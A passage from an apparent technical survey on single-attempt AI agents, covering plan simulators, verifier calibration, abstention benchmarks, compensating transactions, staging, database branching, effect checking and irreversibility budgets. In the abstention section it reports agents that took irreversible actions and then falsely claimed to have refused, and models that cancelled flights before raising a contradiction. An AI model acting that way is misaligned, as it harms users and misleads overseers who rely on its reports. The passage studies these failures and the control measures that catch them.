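The predictions were still often wrong. With a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the simulator predicted 82.2 per cent of replies correctly on OfficeBench and 41.1 per cent on AppWorld, compared with 5.94 and 6.87 per cent for SIMIA. If errors were independent, a simulator with 41.1 per cent accuracy would make five correct predictions in a row only about 1 per cent of the time. The agent succeeded much more often than that, so many of the errors must have been harmless. In some examples, the simulator returned the right records in the wrong order.

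### Simulators run by software

When someone can write down how a system behaves, software can calculate the outcome of a plan. *DynaDrive-Bench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that plan a person's driving for a day, including when to leave and where to park. The city is simulated, and the agent cannot fully foresee its traffic, crashes and queues. The agent earns up to 100 points for each of the 144 test days, depending on time, lateness and cost, but none for a day it does not complete.

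The SimAct method gives the agent a tool that accepts up to four plans. The software copies the current situation into a forecast version of the city, which contains typical traffic and known incidents but no unexpected events. It runs each plan to the end of the day and recommends the cheapest one that completes the tasks. The agent must simulate before its first action and after any disruption, but it can ignore the recommendation. SimAct raised the average score of eight models from 34.6 to 48.2.

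On two of the models, Hu and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent wrote its own forecasts.

| Version | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No rehearsal | 29.6 | 27.5 |
| Model predicts the outcomes itself | 24.1 | 34.0 |
| Software predicts, without a recommendation | 32.2 | 41.2 |
| Software predicts and recommends (SimAct) | 37.5 | 44.3 |

Replacing the model's forecasts with the software's raised scores by seven or eight points. Another part of SimAct's advantage comes from ranking plans with the same cost formula that the benchmark uses for scoring, which the agents did not know. When the recommendation did not use that formula, DeepSeek scored only 30.3 and Luna 39.8.

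*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) helps explain why a model's own forecasts add so little. Chen and Chen had three models choose among four actions at 1,590 points in ALFWorld, a household simulation. Showing the models the true outcome of each action raised the share of correct choices by 8 to 11 points. The models' own predictions changed it by at most 1.2 points. Yet over whole tasks, self-prediction raised one model's success from 81.3 to 90.3 per cent, although two thirds of the objects it expected to find were not there. Reminding the model of what it had already seen at each place produced two thirds of that gain. Self-prediction seems to have helped mainly as a reminder, which adds no new facts about the environment.

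Some simulators combine both approaches. In *TESS* (2026), a system for planning household tasks, a language model writes one Python function for each type of action, such as opening something. The functions then calculate what each action changes, so the same action always has the same effect, but a mistake in a function is also repeated every time it runs.

Agents may not use a simulator even when it is accurate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents try out actions in an exact copy of their environment. Some agents used it in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and most models outside the GPT-5 family did slightly worse with it. These models are now old, but SimAct addresses the same problem by requiring the agent to simulate first. SimAct's advice raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 50.7 to 59.7, but requiring the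 model to follow the recommendation lowered its score to 40.6, because its own choice of departure time was better than the simulator's.

Before relying on a simulator, an operator should compare its scores with those from real runs. Ren, He and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *OrchBench* for plans that divide a task among several agents. Their simulator uses fixed rules to calculate how much information is lost when one agent passes its work to another. It does not call the agents, and it needed only 1.3 per cent of the tokens used in a real run.

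Across six models, the simulated scores had a correlation of 0.816 with the quality of real work in Claude Code, but six is a very small sample, and leaving out one model lowered the correlation to 0.421. The simulator's estimates of time and token use correlated negatively with the real figures (−0.264 and −0.607), which Ren and colleagues attribute to differences between agent frameworks. An operator could use such a simulator to screen plans for quality, but not to predict how much time or how many tokens they would take.

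The simulator was also good at suggesting repairs. On 20 tasks, the researchers used it to find one missing transfer of information, which they added to the plan. Simulated quality more than tripled, from 0.15 to 0.51, while the score for real work rose from 3.75 to 4.15 out of 5. The simulator correctly predicted an improvement but greatly exaggerated its size.

### How a simulator's mistakes reach the live run

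An invented record is hard to spot because it looks like any other reply. In one of Li and colleagues' AppWorld examples, the user asks how much money they have sent on Venmo this month. SIMIA's description of the system contained no payment records, so it predicted an empty list and a total of zero. The user had actually made 16 payments totaling $1,029. In another case, the description left out a spreadsheet, and SIMIA predicted a file-not-found error. An agent that relied on this error might create a new spreadsheet and plan the rest of the task around it.

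Reading the real system prevents such inventions, but the data the simulator reads can go out of date. Li and colleagues assume that the system doesn't change during the rehearsal, whereas in DynaDrive-Bench even the live car-park data are 5 to 15 minutes old. Suppose three flights to Lisbon cost $210, $220 and $230, but the simulator has an old price of $150 for the third. The agent will choose the third flight and pay the highest fare. The more fares it compares, the more likely it is that one of them is wrongly listed as too low. If the program stops any purchase above $160, the agent won't overpay, but it will have used its attempt without booking anything.

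The same selection effect applies to whole plans. Suppose every candidate is bad, but each has a 5 per cent chance of looking perfect because of a gap in the simulator. With one candidate, the agent is misled 5 per cent of the time. With 16, the chance that at least one looks perfect is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 per cent. More rehearsals still helped in the experiments described here, because they also produced more good plans. But for GPT-5.4, the difference between the reading simulator and real execution grew on all three benchmarks as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16, including from 20 to 28 points on AppWorld.

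A learned simulator can miss failures that are absent from its training data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators trained on 10,000 rows of data from a walking robot, none of which included a fall. Control programs trained in these simulators let the robot fall in at most 0.2 per cent of episodes inside them. When the same programs ran in a physics engine, the robot fell in all 80 episodes. A simulator of business software trained only on successful bookings could likewise fail to predict refusals.

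Language models show a milder form of the problem. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports that when a language model simulated the board game Diplomacy without knowing the other players' moves, plans looked more successful than they did in the real game engine. Chen and Chen traced one such error. An agent standing at a bin had to pick up a CD, and at first it correctly rated this action highest, at 7.34. It then predicted that going to the bin, where it already was, would reveal the CD. This prediction raised the move's rating from 6.82 to 7.47, so the agent chose it. When the true outcome ("Nothing happens.") replaced the prediction, the rating fell to 5.04.

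EnvACE's training carries a related risk. It rewards the model when the task succeeds, whether or not the imagined replies match real ones, so the model could learn to imagine an environment in which tasks are too easy. Its better scores in live execution suggest that this was not the main effect of training.

A simulator's average accuracy is a poor guide to its safety. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that a simulator should be judged by the worst error an agent can exploit on the paths it finds. It proposes training the simulator against an opponent that searches for plans whose simulated and real values differ most. An operator could test a simulator in a similar way, by looking for bad plans that score well in the simulator.

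DynaDrive-Bench also shows that a plan that succeeds when rehearsed on a forecast can fail when unexpected events occur. A conventional planner found the best schedule for each day on the forecast and followed it without checking live conditions, changing it only if the user's request changed. It completed all 144 days on the forecast but only 113 in the simulated city, where there were crashes and queues. Missed appointments accounted for 21 of the 31 failures. The test days were deliberately difficult, but the planner also left little room for delay. An agent with one attempt should rehearse its plan under several conditions, such as a late flight or a full car park, and prefer a plan that works in most of them to the one that looks best on the forecast.

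### When reading is costly or changes something

Li and colleagues treat reading as safe, and their method makes many read requests. Sixteen candidates with ten actions each, at six reads per action, could require 960 requests before the agent does anything. Making four predictions per step could quadruple that number. At one cent per request, 960 requests would cost $9.60, which is reasonable for booking a holiday but not for booking a taxi. A service may also limit the number of requests, in which case the rehearsal could use up the quota that the live run needs.

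Some reads change the system. Opening a message can mark it as read, following a single-use link can invalidate it, and asking for a quotation may place a temporary hold on a room. In the Toronto laboratory, each measurement consumed part of the sample. A tool's name doesn't reliably show whether it changes anything. `book_hotel` may only search, and `get_quote` could make a reservation. Someone has to establish what each call does before the simulator may use it.

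Simulation cannot always replace a look at the real system. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a driver about to change lanes. A simulator can imagine a safe lane change, but the driver has to look to know whether a car is in the blind spot. A read is worth making when the chance that it changes the plan, multiplied by the benefit of the change, outweighs the effort of making it. Checking the rental desk's opening hours easily passes this test, but looking up the same fare for each of 16 candidates does not. The simulator can avoid most of those lookups by sharing one recent result among the candidates.

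## Deciding whether a plan is good enough to run

The agent's best plan after checks and rehearsals may still be a poor one. Whether the agent should run it or leave the attempt unused depends on how likely it is to work and how much harm a failure would do.

### The level a plan has to reach

Let *p* be the estimated chance that the plan succeeds. With *V* (the value of a success), *H* (the harm from a failed run) and *c* (the cost of a run) as in the model of retries, running the plan is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*H* − *c* on average. The tokens already spent on drafting don't count, because the agent cannot get them back. Dropping the task gains and loses nothing, so the plan has to clear the same level as a retry:

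*p* > (*H* + *c*) / (*V* + *H*)

A correct Lisbon booking is worth $200 and a run costs $2. If the flight is non-refundable and a failure does $400 of harm, a plan needs a chance of success above 402/600, or 67 per cent, to be worth running. A plan with a 60 per cent chance would lose $42 on average. With free cancellation and $10 of harm, the threshold drops to 6 per cent, so almost any plan is worth trying.

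An operator who is unsure how much harm a failure would cause can instead calculate the highest failure cost at which the plan is still worth running. A plan with a 90 per cent chance of success is worth running as long as a failure costs less than $1,780.

### Scores that can stand in for probabilities

The rule requires a probability, but a verifier produces a score. Scores are calibrated if they match actual success rates, so that about 70 per cent of the plans with a score of 70 per cent work. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a verifier's scores are from those rates. Testers sort the plans by score into groups, usually ten, and find the gap between the average score and the success rate in each group. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. An ECE of 0.10 means that the scores differ from the success rates by ten percentage points on average.

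AUROC, used earlier to evaluate a critic, measures only how well the scores rank successes above failures. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. If a verifier halved all its scores, its AUROC would stay the same, but no score would exceed 50 per cent, so an agent that required 67 per cent would never run a plan.

LeVine and colleagues divided RubricRefine's checklist scores by ten and compared them with what happened when the programs ran. The scores helped distinguish programs that succeeded from those that failed, with an AUROC of 0.796 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.764 for GPT-4.1. But their calibration error (ECE) was 0.106 and 0.115 respectively, and an error of about ten percentage points matters when a plan is close to the required level.

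The smaller Gemma 4 26B was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.165. Its programs that scored 6 out of 10 were right 60 per cent of the time and those that scored 8 were never right, but 87 per cent of those with the top score were right.

That is enough for deciding when to stop repairing, because the repair loop only checks whether a draft has scored 10. Any lower score leads to another repair while rounds remain, so it doesn't matter here that the drafts Gemma scores 6 are better than those it scores 8. It does matter if no draft reaches 10, because RubricRefine then runs the highest-scoring one, which could be an 8. With a verifier like Gemma, handing the task back at that point seems safer.

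Gemma's top score was less reliable on drafts that had not been through the repair loop. The same model scored both sets of programs in the table.

| Programs scored by Gemma | Number | AUROC | ECE | Right at the top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the repair loop | 580 | 0.795 | 0.165 | 87% |
| Independent drafts, five per task | 2,160 | 0.700 | 0.210 | 77% |

The drop was largest on travel planning, where Gemma's single drafts were almost never right. Only 13 of 135 sets of five drafts contained a program with the top score, and in all 13 the program chosen to run was wrong.

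The reliability of a verifier's top score depends partly on the share of drafts that are correct. Suppose a verifier gives the top score to 90 per cent of correct programs and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If half of the drafts are correct, 90 per cent of those with the top score will be correct. If only 3 per cent of drafts are correct, the figure falls to 22 per cent, although the verifier is no worse. Repair raises the share of correct programs before the verifier gives its final score, so a success rate measured on repaired programs doesn't carry over to first drafts or to harder tasks.

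Gemma's top-scoring programs, with a success rate of 87 per cent, would meet the threshold for the non-refundable trip, and would still meet it if a failure cost up to about $1,320. An operator with different tools would have to measure the success rate again in a test environment. Even with 100 top-scoring plans, the estimate would be uncertain by about seven percentage points either way.

### Predicting failure from the task alone

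Some researchers try to predict success before the agent has written anything. In Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, the method comes from educational testing. Each agent has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *β*, and the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *β*))

An agent succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and 73 per cent of the time when its ability is one point higher. Ge and colleagues estimated ability and difficulty from past results, then trained a simple model to predict the difficulty of new tasks from their content. On SWE-bench Verified tasks the model had not seen, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.841.

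This figure is less impressive than it looks. Ignoring the task and predicting each agent's average success rate already gave an AUROC of 0.718. The model was also given the correct solution and the official tests, which an operator would not have before a live run. With the problem statement alone, the AUROC was 0.786. On two benchmarks absent from the method's training, it was only 0.67 to 0.74. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also reports that success is predictable in advance, but its features also include the correct patch.

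Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, found the same weakness in AUROC across 17 agent benchmarks. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.715, because stronger agents succeed more often. They therefore measured how well their predictions ranked the tasks within each benchmark. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship, was 0.399 when the predictor had seen other tasks from the benchmark and 0.225 when it had not.

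Even with a single agent, a high AUROC may reflect differences between tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two bugs in the web framework Django. An agent fixed one in nine attempts out of ten and the other in one out of ten. A predictor that gave every attempt at the easy bug a 10 per cent risk of failure and every attempt at the hard one 90 per cent would have an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts. Within each bug's ten attempts, its AUROC would be 0.5, because all ten get the same score.

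The same thing happened on 80,036 recorded runs of coding agents. A predictor that used only how often each model failed each task had an AUROC of 0.945 overall but exactly 0.5 within tasks. EarlyEval, a released failure predictor, reached up to 0.72 overall before the agent's first action, but again 0.5 within tasks. LeVine and colleagues' AUROC figures also combine programs from different tasks, so they may partly measure which tasks are easy.

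Task difficulty is still useful for deciding whether to run an agent or abstain. If an agent fails nine times out of ten on a certain kind of booking, the operator should not let it try a non-refundable one. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a budget of two million tokens. A policy that chose tasks partly by another model's success rates solved 162, while taking the tasks in turn solved 53, although the policy was also given each task's average token use in advance. But task difficulty cannot show which of two drafts for the same trip is better. That requires a verifier that reads the drafts, and its AUROC should come from comparing drafts for the same task.

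Related predictors use the structure and prompts of a multi-agent workflow to estimate whether it will succeed. *GLOW* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used one instead of test runs when searching for good workflows. This cut the search time by 98.7 per cent and lowered the final score by an average of 0.031.

### Agents that should have stopped

An agent can also judge for itself whether to act. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated systems. The tasks in a pair differ by one change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a contradictory instruction or a broken tool. An agent gets a pair right only if it completes the normal task and refuses or asks a question on the altered one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

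The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6 per cent of the normal tasks but abstained correctly on only 59.1 per cent of the altered ones. They did no better when a mistake would change the system, abstaining correctly on 58.5 per cent of the tasks that called for a change and 61.8 per cent of those that only called for information.

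In 115 of the runs on altered tasks (2.6 per cent), the agent acted and then claimed to have refused. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this in roughly one in ten runs where the task called for a change to the system. Such a claim hides the damage from the user, as did the false reports of success in Lia and Dipta's experiment.

When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight, which was irreversible, before they pointed out the contradiction. In another 17.8 per cent of runs, the agent didn't take the action but also didn't refuse or ask. Liu and colleagues count these runs as failures, although they didn't harm the external system.

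Much of this is avoidable under the single-attempt rule. In 63 per cent of the pairs, the reason to stop was visible in the instruction or the list of tools, so a check before execution could have caught it. In the rest, the agent had to use its tools to find the problem. A program can allow for some of these cases by making the irreversible call last. For example, it can search for a suitable new flight and cancel the old one only if it finds a replacement.

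These models are now a generation old, but newer ones have a similar weakness. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 97 tasks in industrial quality control. The agent has to work out whether the data justify the next step. For example, it should analyse variation in a product only if the measuring gauge is precise enough. If the gauge fails the check, the agent should stop or switch to another analysis. The benchmark includes both passing and failing data for the same point in a task, so an agent could not do well by always stopping.

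The models made the right choice in 92 per cent of the cases where they should have proceeded, but only 19 per cent of those where they should have stopped or diverted. In 174 of the errors, the agent had correctly recorded the failed check before it ran the analysis that the check ruled out. Only 6 of the 234 first attempts at the 18 tasks that required diverting completed the correct alternative route.

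The 19 per cent figure exaggerates the practical problem, because the forbidden step was only a calculation on generated data and counted as an error even if the agent ignored the result in its report. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that agents had relied on invalid evidence in 47 per cent of the cases where they should have stopped or diverted, with an uncertainty range of 31 to 61 per cent. Even that rate would be far too high for an agent that makes payments.

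A more accurate estimate of *p* does not help if the agent runs the plan even when the estimate is too low. The harness can instead enforce the threshold in ordinary code, by blocking the run if the verifier's score is below it.

### What needless stops and questions cost

Telling an agent that it may stop can make it stop too often. Peng and colleagues repeated their test with instructions stating that a justified stop counted as completing the task. GPT-6 Astra's correct decisions to stop or divert rose from 23 to 79 per cent, but its correct decisions to proceed fell from 82 to 67 per cent. Twelve of the 13 models still got fewer than half of the stop-or-divert decisions right.

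Whether Astra's trade is worthwhile depends on how common bad plans are. Suppose a share *q* of plans should not run, and treat every lost decision to proceed as a needless stop. The new instructions then pay off if

0.56 × *qH* > 0.15 × (1 − *q*)*V*

If half of an agent's plans are bad, a general instruction to be cautious is worthwhile when a failure does more than about a quarter as much harm as a success does good. If one in ten is bad, a failure has to do more than 2.4 times as much harm, or more than $480 for a trip worth $200. The better the agent's plans already are, the more you lose by telling it to be cautious.

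More specific instructions had mixed results. In a follow-up on 32 of the tasks, stating the statistical rules raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's correct stop-or-divert decisions by 25 points to 44 per cent, with almost no loss elsewhere. The same wording lowered Astra's score on decisions to proceed by 42 points. On 16 genomics tasks with a detailed protocol, three OpenAI models stopped correctly in 62 of 72 cases, but these tasks differed from the industrial ones in several other ways. An operator should therefore test such an instruction on the model in use, and count needless stops as well as bad runs.

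An agent can abstain without dropping the task. Liu and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian for a checkpoint that blocks a doubtful call and then asks for clarification, checks further or hands the task to a person. AgentAbstain counts a needless question as a failure, just like a needless refusal, although a question usually does much less harm.

The threshold rule can include that cost. Let *k* be the cost of asking, including the person's time and any delay, and *h* the chance that the task succeeds with the person's help. Asking is then worth *hV* − (1 − *h*)*H* − *c* − *k*, and the agent should run the plan without asking only if

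*p* > *h* − *k* / (*V* + *H*)

The table applies this to the Lisbon trip, assuming that a question costs $15 and that the booking succeeds 95 per cent of the time with a person's help.

| Harm of a failed run | Chance needed if the alternative is no trip | Chance needed if the agent can ask |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 6% | 88% |
| $100 | 34% | 90% |
| $400 | 67% | 92.5% |

When help is available, the required level is high even if failures do little harm, because a failed booking also loses the $200 that a correct one would have earned. Gemma's top-scoring programs, at 87 per cent, fall just short of the required level in the first row. In the last row, asking about each one would gain an average of $33 per trip.

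The result depends on the person's time and attention. If asking the person cost $60, the required level for the non-refundable trip would fall to 85 per cent, and Gemma could run its top-scoring programs without asking. Someone who has to approve every booking may also stop reading the plans carefully, which would lower *h* and the benefit of asking.

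## Making live steps reversible so that correction stays possible

A plan can be less certain if its failure would do less harm. An operator can therefore try to reduce the harm instead of perfecting the plan, by changing the system so that mistakes can be undone or caught before they become permanent. The agent could then act, look at the result and correct itself, which the single-attempt rule forbids.

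Few agent systems offer rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

### Compensating actions

In a database, a transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. The database usually ensures this by locking the records until the whole group is finished. A booking that pauses for a customer's decisions could lock an airline's seats for hours. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a transaction into a series of short ones, a saga, in which each step takes effect at once. Each step *T* has a compensating action *C* that offsets it. The system guarantees one of two sequences:

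- *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ if every step succeeds
- *T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁ if the saga has to stop after step *j*

In the Lisbon trip, the car booking fails after the flight and hotel have gone through, so the system cancels the hotel and then the flight. To do this it needs the booking references, which the original program lost when it stopped. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested that each step could store whatever its compensating action might need.

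Their example, also an airline, shows why compensation differs from restoring a backup. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, the agent makes the 41st and another customer makes the 42nd. Resetting the total to 40 would erase the other customer's seat, so the cancellation has to subtract one from the current total. Cancelling also doesn't recover a cancellation fee or unsend a confirmation email, and a non-refundable fare has no useful compensating action.

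The system doesn't always have to go back to the beginning. With a save point after the hotel booking, it can keep the flight and the hotel while the agent tries another rental company. This is better for the traveller than cancelling everything.

Compensation can also fail. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software developers, advises making each compensating step idempotent, so that it can be repeated safely. It also warns that compensation logic is specific to each application, so someone has to write a cancellation procedure for every kind of booking. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that other agents make compensation harder. If a second agent has already arranged an airport transfer for the flight, cancelling the ticket leaves the traveller with a useless transfer.

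### Idempotent calls and staged writes

To make a booking idempotent, the agent attaches a unique key to the request, such as `lisbon-trip-flight`. If the reply gets lost, the agent resends the request with the same key, and the airline returns the existing booking instead of selling a second ticket. This prevents the duplicate payments described earlier, but only if the airline's system supports such keys. It doesn't help when the first request was wrong. If the agent booked the wrong date, the corrected request needs a new key and buys another ticket, while the original booking remains.

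Staging delays an action until the steps it depends on have succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and combines staging with compensation. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can compensate by cancelling them later, possibly for a fee. It holds back the email and tells the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

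The drawback is that a held action can't return a real result. This hardly matters for an email, but a held ticket purchase produces no booking reference for later steps, and the fare may rise while the agent waits. Staging a purchase works much better if the airline can reserve a seat at a fixed price for a few hours.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether workflows that were eventually cancelled still sent emails. They ran 100 trials for each of five reasons for cancelling, such as a tool failure or a time-out.

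| Method | Emails that escaped from 500 cancelled workflows |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone (a saga) | 400 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong category | 300 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Atomix's zero escapes follow almost directly from its design, which holds back the email, and two older methods that do the same matched it. The 300 escapes after a wrong classification are more informative, because they show that the protection depends on developers correctly writing the categories for each tool by hand.

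In a second test, with simulated retail customers and a 30 per cent chance of a fault at each tool call, Atomix completed 57 per cent of 30 tasks without leaving unwanted changes. Six alternatives completed 0 to 7 per cent, but restoring a checkpoint and replaying completed 53 per cent, only one task fewer than Atomix. Atomix's advantage over that simpler method is that it controls irreversible actions, not that it recovers better from faults.

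Even Atomix can't make two irreversible actions succeed or fail together. If the flight and the hotel are both non-refundable, it has to release one purchase first, and the second may then fail. Only the airline and the hotel could prevent this, by supporting a shared procedure for confirming both bookings. *Cordon* (2026), a similar system, guarantees rollback only for local state that it can recover. Once an action has reached an outside system, it can only be audited or compensated for.

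### Giving the agent copies of a database

An agent can experiment more freely if it works on a database branch, a separate writable copy that shares unchanged data with the original. Suppose an agent is adding loyalty tiers to a customer database. It creates a branch and adds a tier column, then creates a second branch from the first and assigns customers to tiers there. If nearly all customers end up in the lowest tier, it discards the second branch and tries other thresholds in a new branch from the first. Unlike a simulated rehearsal, this runs on the real database software, so the agent sees the actual result instead of a prediction.

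A travel company could give each possible Lisbon itinerary its own branch of the company's booking records. But the branches would not include the airline's seats, so calling `book_flight` from any branch would still buy a real ticket.

Making many branches is also slow. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five kinds of work that agents might do, allowing two hours for each. The table shows the number of steps completed by Neon and Dolt, two databases built for branching, and by savepoints, an older feature of the PostgreSQL database that lets a program return to an earlier point in a transaction.

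| Work | Steps required | Neon | Dolt | PostgreSQL savepoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | All | Unable to run it |
| Reproducing a failure | 10 | All | All | All |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | All | Unable to run it |
| Tree search over possible plans | 1,000 | 33 | 170 | Unable to run it |
| Simulating possible futures | 1,000 | 348 | Did not finish | All |

Neon gives each branch its own computing resources, so queries stay fast, but it was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches and 1,500 times slower at switching between them. Its cloud service also allowed only 20 active branches at once. Dolt creates branches almost instantly, but its reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Savepoints add little overhead but allow only one alternative at a time, because going back to a savepoint discards the current alternative.

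The comparison is somewhat unfair to Neon, which ran as a remote service while Dolt ran on the researchers' own server. But no system handled all five kinds of work, and none finished the tree search, in which an agent keeps many partial plans open and returns to the promising ones. These databases can easily support an agent comparing three itineraries. An agent with a thousand plans would probably do better to reject most of them before creating any branches.

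### Comparing the changes made with the changes approved

Rollback is useful only if something detects the mistake in time. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that compares what an operation changed with what the application had approved. In the paper's main example, an agent has to mark invoice 4711 as paid, but a database trigger, a rule that runs automatically after certain changes, also adds a notification that nobody approved.

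1. **Approve an outcome.** The application specifies that the invoice's status should change from "pending" to "paid" and that nothing else should change. The agent has no part in writing this.
2. **Tie the approval to one execution.** The approval lapses if the relevant facts change, for instance if the supplier goes on a blocklist. It also works only once.
3. **Check the exits.** EffectMatch confirms that it can observe or block every route by which the operation could make a lasting change. If it can't, the operation doesn't start.
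4. **Run the update provisionally.** The database makes the changes inside an open transaction, where it can still reverse them.
5. **Collect the changes.** The records show the new invoice status and the extra notification.
6. **Compare.** The result is "exact" if the changes match the approval, "diverged" if they don't and "indeterminate" if the record may be incomplete. Here it is "diverged", so the database reverses both changes.
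7. **Save the decision.** Later steps, such as reconciling the accounts, must read this record before they start. Only an exact, confirmed result lets them proceed.

The second step matters because an approval can go out of date. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance agent that is allowed to approve claims below $5,000. It approves one for $4,800, but a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200 before the payment goes out. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the paper's controller found 15 approvals that later changes had invalidated. It stopped 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already happened. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so the replay illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that it beats other ways of rechecking.

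Zhang and colleagues tested EffectMatch on 206 simulated tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. They ran each task three times normally, three times with a change left out and three times with a change duplicated. The comparison system discarded the result whenever a tool reported an error.

| Outcome, out of 618 runs | No check | Discard after an error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results saved in normal runs | 618 | 597 | 618 |
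| Wrong results saved after an omitted change | 354 | 138 | 0 |
| Wrong results saved after a duplicated change | 138 | 138 | 0 |

Discarding results after errors missed every harmful duplicate and threw away 21 correct results in which the agent had recovered from an error. EffectMatch made no mistakes, but for these tasks it used the saved result of a correct run as the approved outcome, which nobody has for a new task. On 12 of the tasks, the researchers instead worked out the approved outcome beforehand from the request, the starting data and the business rules. EffectMatch again made no mistakes, saving all 36 correct results and rejecting all 117 wrong ones. The comparison is therefore reliable, and the difficulty is specifying the outcome correctly.

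Another test shows a weakness in methods that rely entirely on checking before execution. It used 38 pairs of operations that looked identical beforehand, although one in each pair had a hidden extra effect. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the information available before execution and allowed 8 of the 38 pairs, so it let through 8 harmless operations and 8 with hidden effects, and blocked 30 of each. No reviewer could have told the two operations in a pair apart using that information. Comparing the changes they actually made distinguished them in all 38 pairs.

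Three live agent set-ups also completed 108 runs of six tasks, using EffectMatch in half of the runs. The agents produced the right result every time, so these runs show that the check fits into ordinary agent software but don't show whether it catches agents' own mistakes. Three runs failed to save their correct results until the researchers fixed how the software finished a task. The check typically added about one millisecond per task on the local simulations.

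For the Lisbon trip, the approved outcome might be one flight below $250, three nights in one hotel and one rental car. If the airline added a $40 seat charge, EffectMatch could detect it from the booking record and stop the agent before it booked the hotel. It couldn't reverse the charge, because it doesn't control the airline's database. In a test on the software platform GitHub, EffectMatch detected all 40 altered titles and blocked the next step, but did not restore the original titles.

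Sources disagree on whether the system may then cancel the flight on its own authority. Under *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, permission for an action includes permission to compensate for it if the conditions for the action no longer hold. Zhang and colleagues require a new approval because a cancellation is another change with its own consequences. Their rule is slower but seems safer when cancelling costs money, since the traveller may prefer paying $40 for a seat to paying $100 to cancel.

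### The irreversibility budget

Some risk of loss remains even with these safeguards, and it adds up over many tasks. Fifty agents that each make one sensible purchase can together spend far more than their owner would have approved. The single-attempt rule doesn't prevent this because it limits each task separately.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, propose a shared limit. (Both also worked on Atomix.) Before each action, the software estimates how much of its value would remain lost after refunds, cancellations and other recovery. It charges that amount to the agent, to the workflow the agent belongs to and to the organisation that owns it. The action goes ahead only if, at all three levels,

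amount already charged + new charge ≤ budget

Because recovery is uncertain, the charge is set high enough to cover the loss in, say, 95 per cent of cases. The agent never sets the charge. The figures come from the tool's specification and a trusted pricing service, and the software identifies the type of action from the tool and the request it sends, so the agent can't lower the charge by describing a final payment as refundable. If the software doesn't recognise an action, it charges the rate of the most expensive type that fits. The operator, or whoever else is responsible for the budget, sets its size.

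Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each spend up to $50,000 per order and whose owner would tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable exposure. On average, 25 per cent of a purchase's value was unrecoverable, but to be safe the budget counted 52 per cent. A $15,000 order therefore used $7,800 of the budget, which allowed 32 such orders. On average, $3,750 of each order would be unrecoverable, or $120,000 in total, a little under half of the limit.

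When news of a price rise prompted all the agents to buy at once, exposure under individual spending limits reached 2.4 times the owner's limit on average. With 1,000 agents, it reached 48 times the owner's limit. The shared budget kept exposure at about 0.48 times that limit at every fleet size, and no run exceeded it. But the shared budget also lost business, because it allowed only 14 per cent of the purchases in the rush and then blocked ordinary ones until it was replenished.

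These results depend on correct charges. When the charges were half the correct amount, 32 per cent of runs exceeded the limit. When the rush also cut the recoverable share from 75 to 25 per cent, 59 per cent exceeded it, although the accounts still showed the spending as safe. Travel bookings have the same weakness, because if an airline stops paying refunds, every refundable ticket the agents bought from it becomes a loss at the same time.

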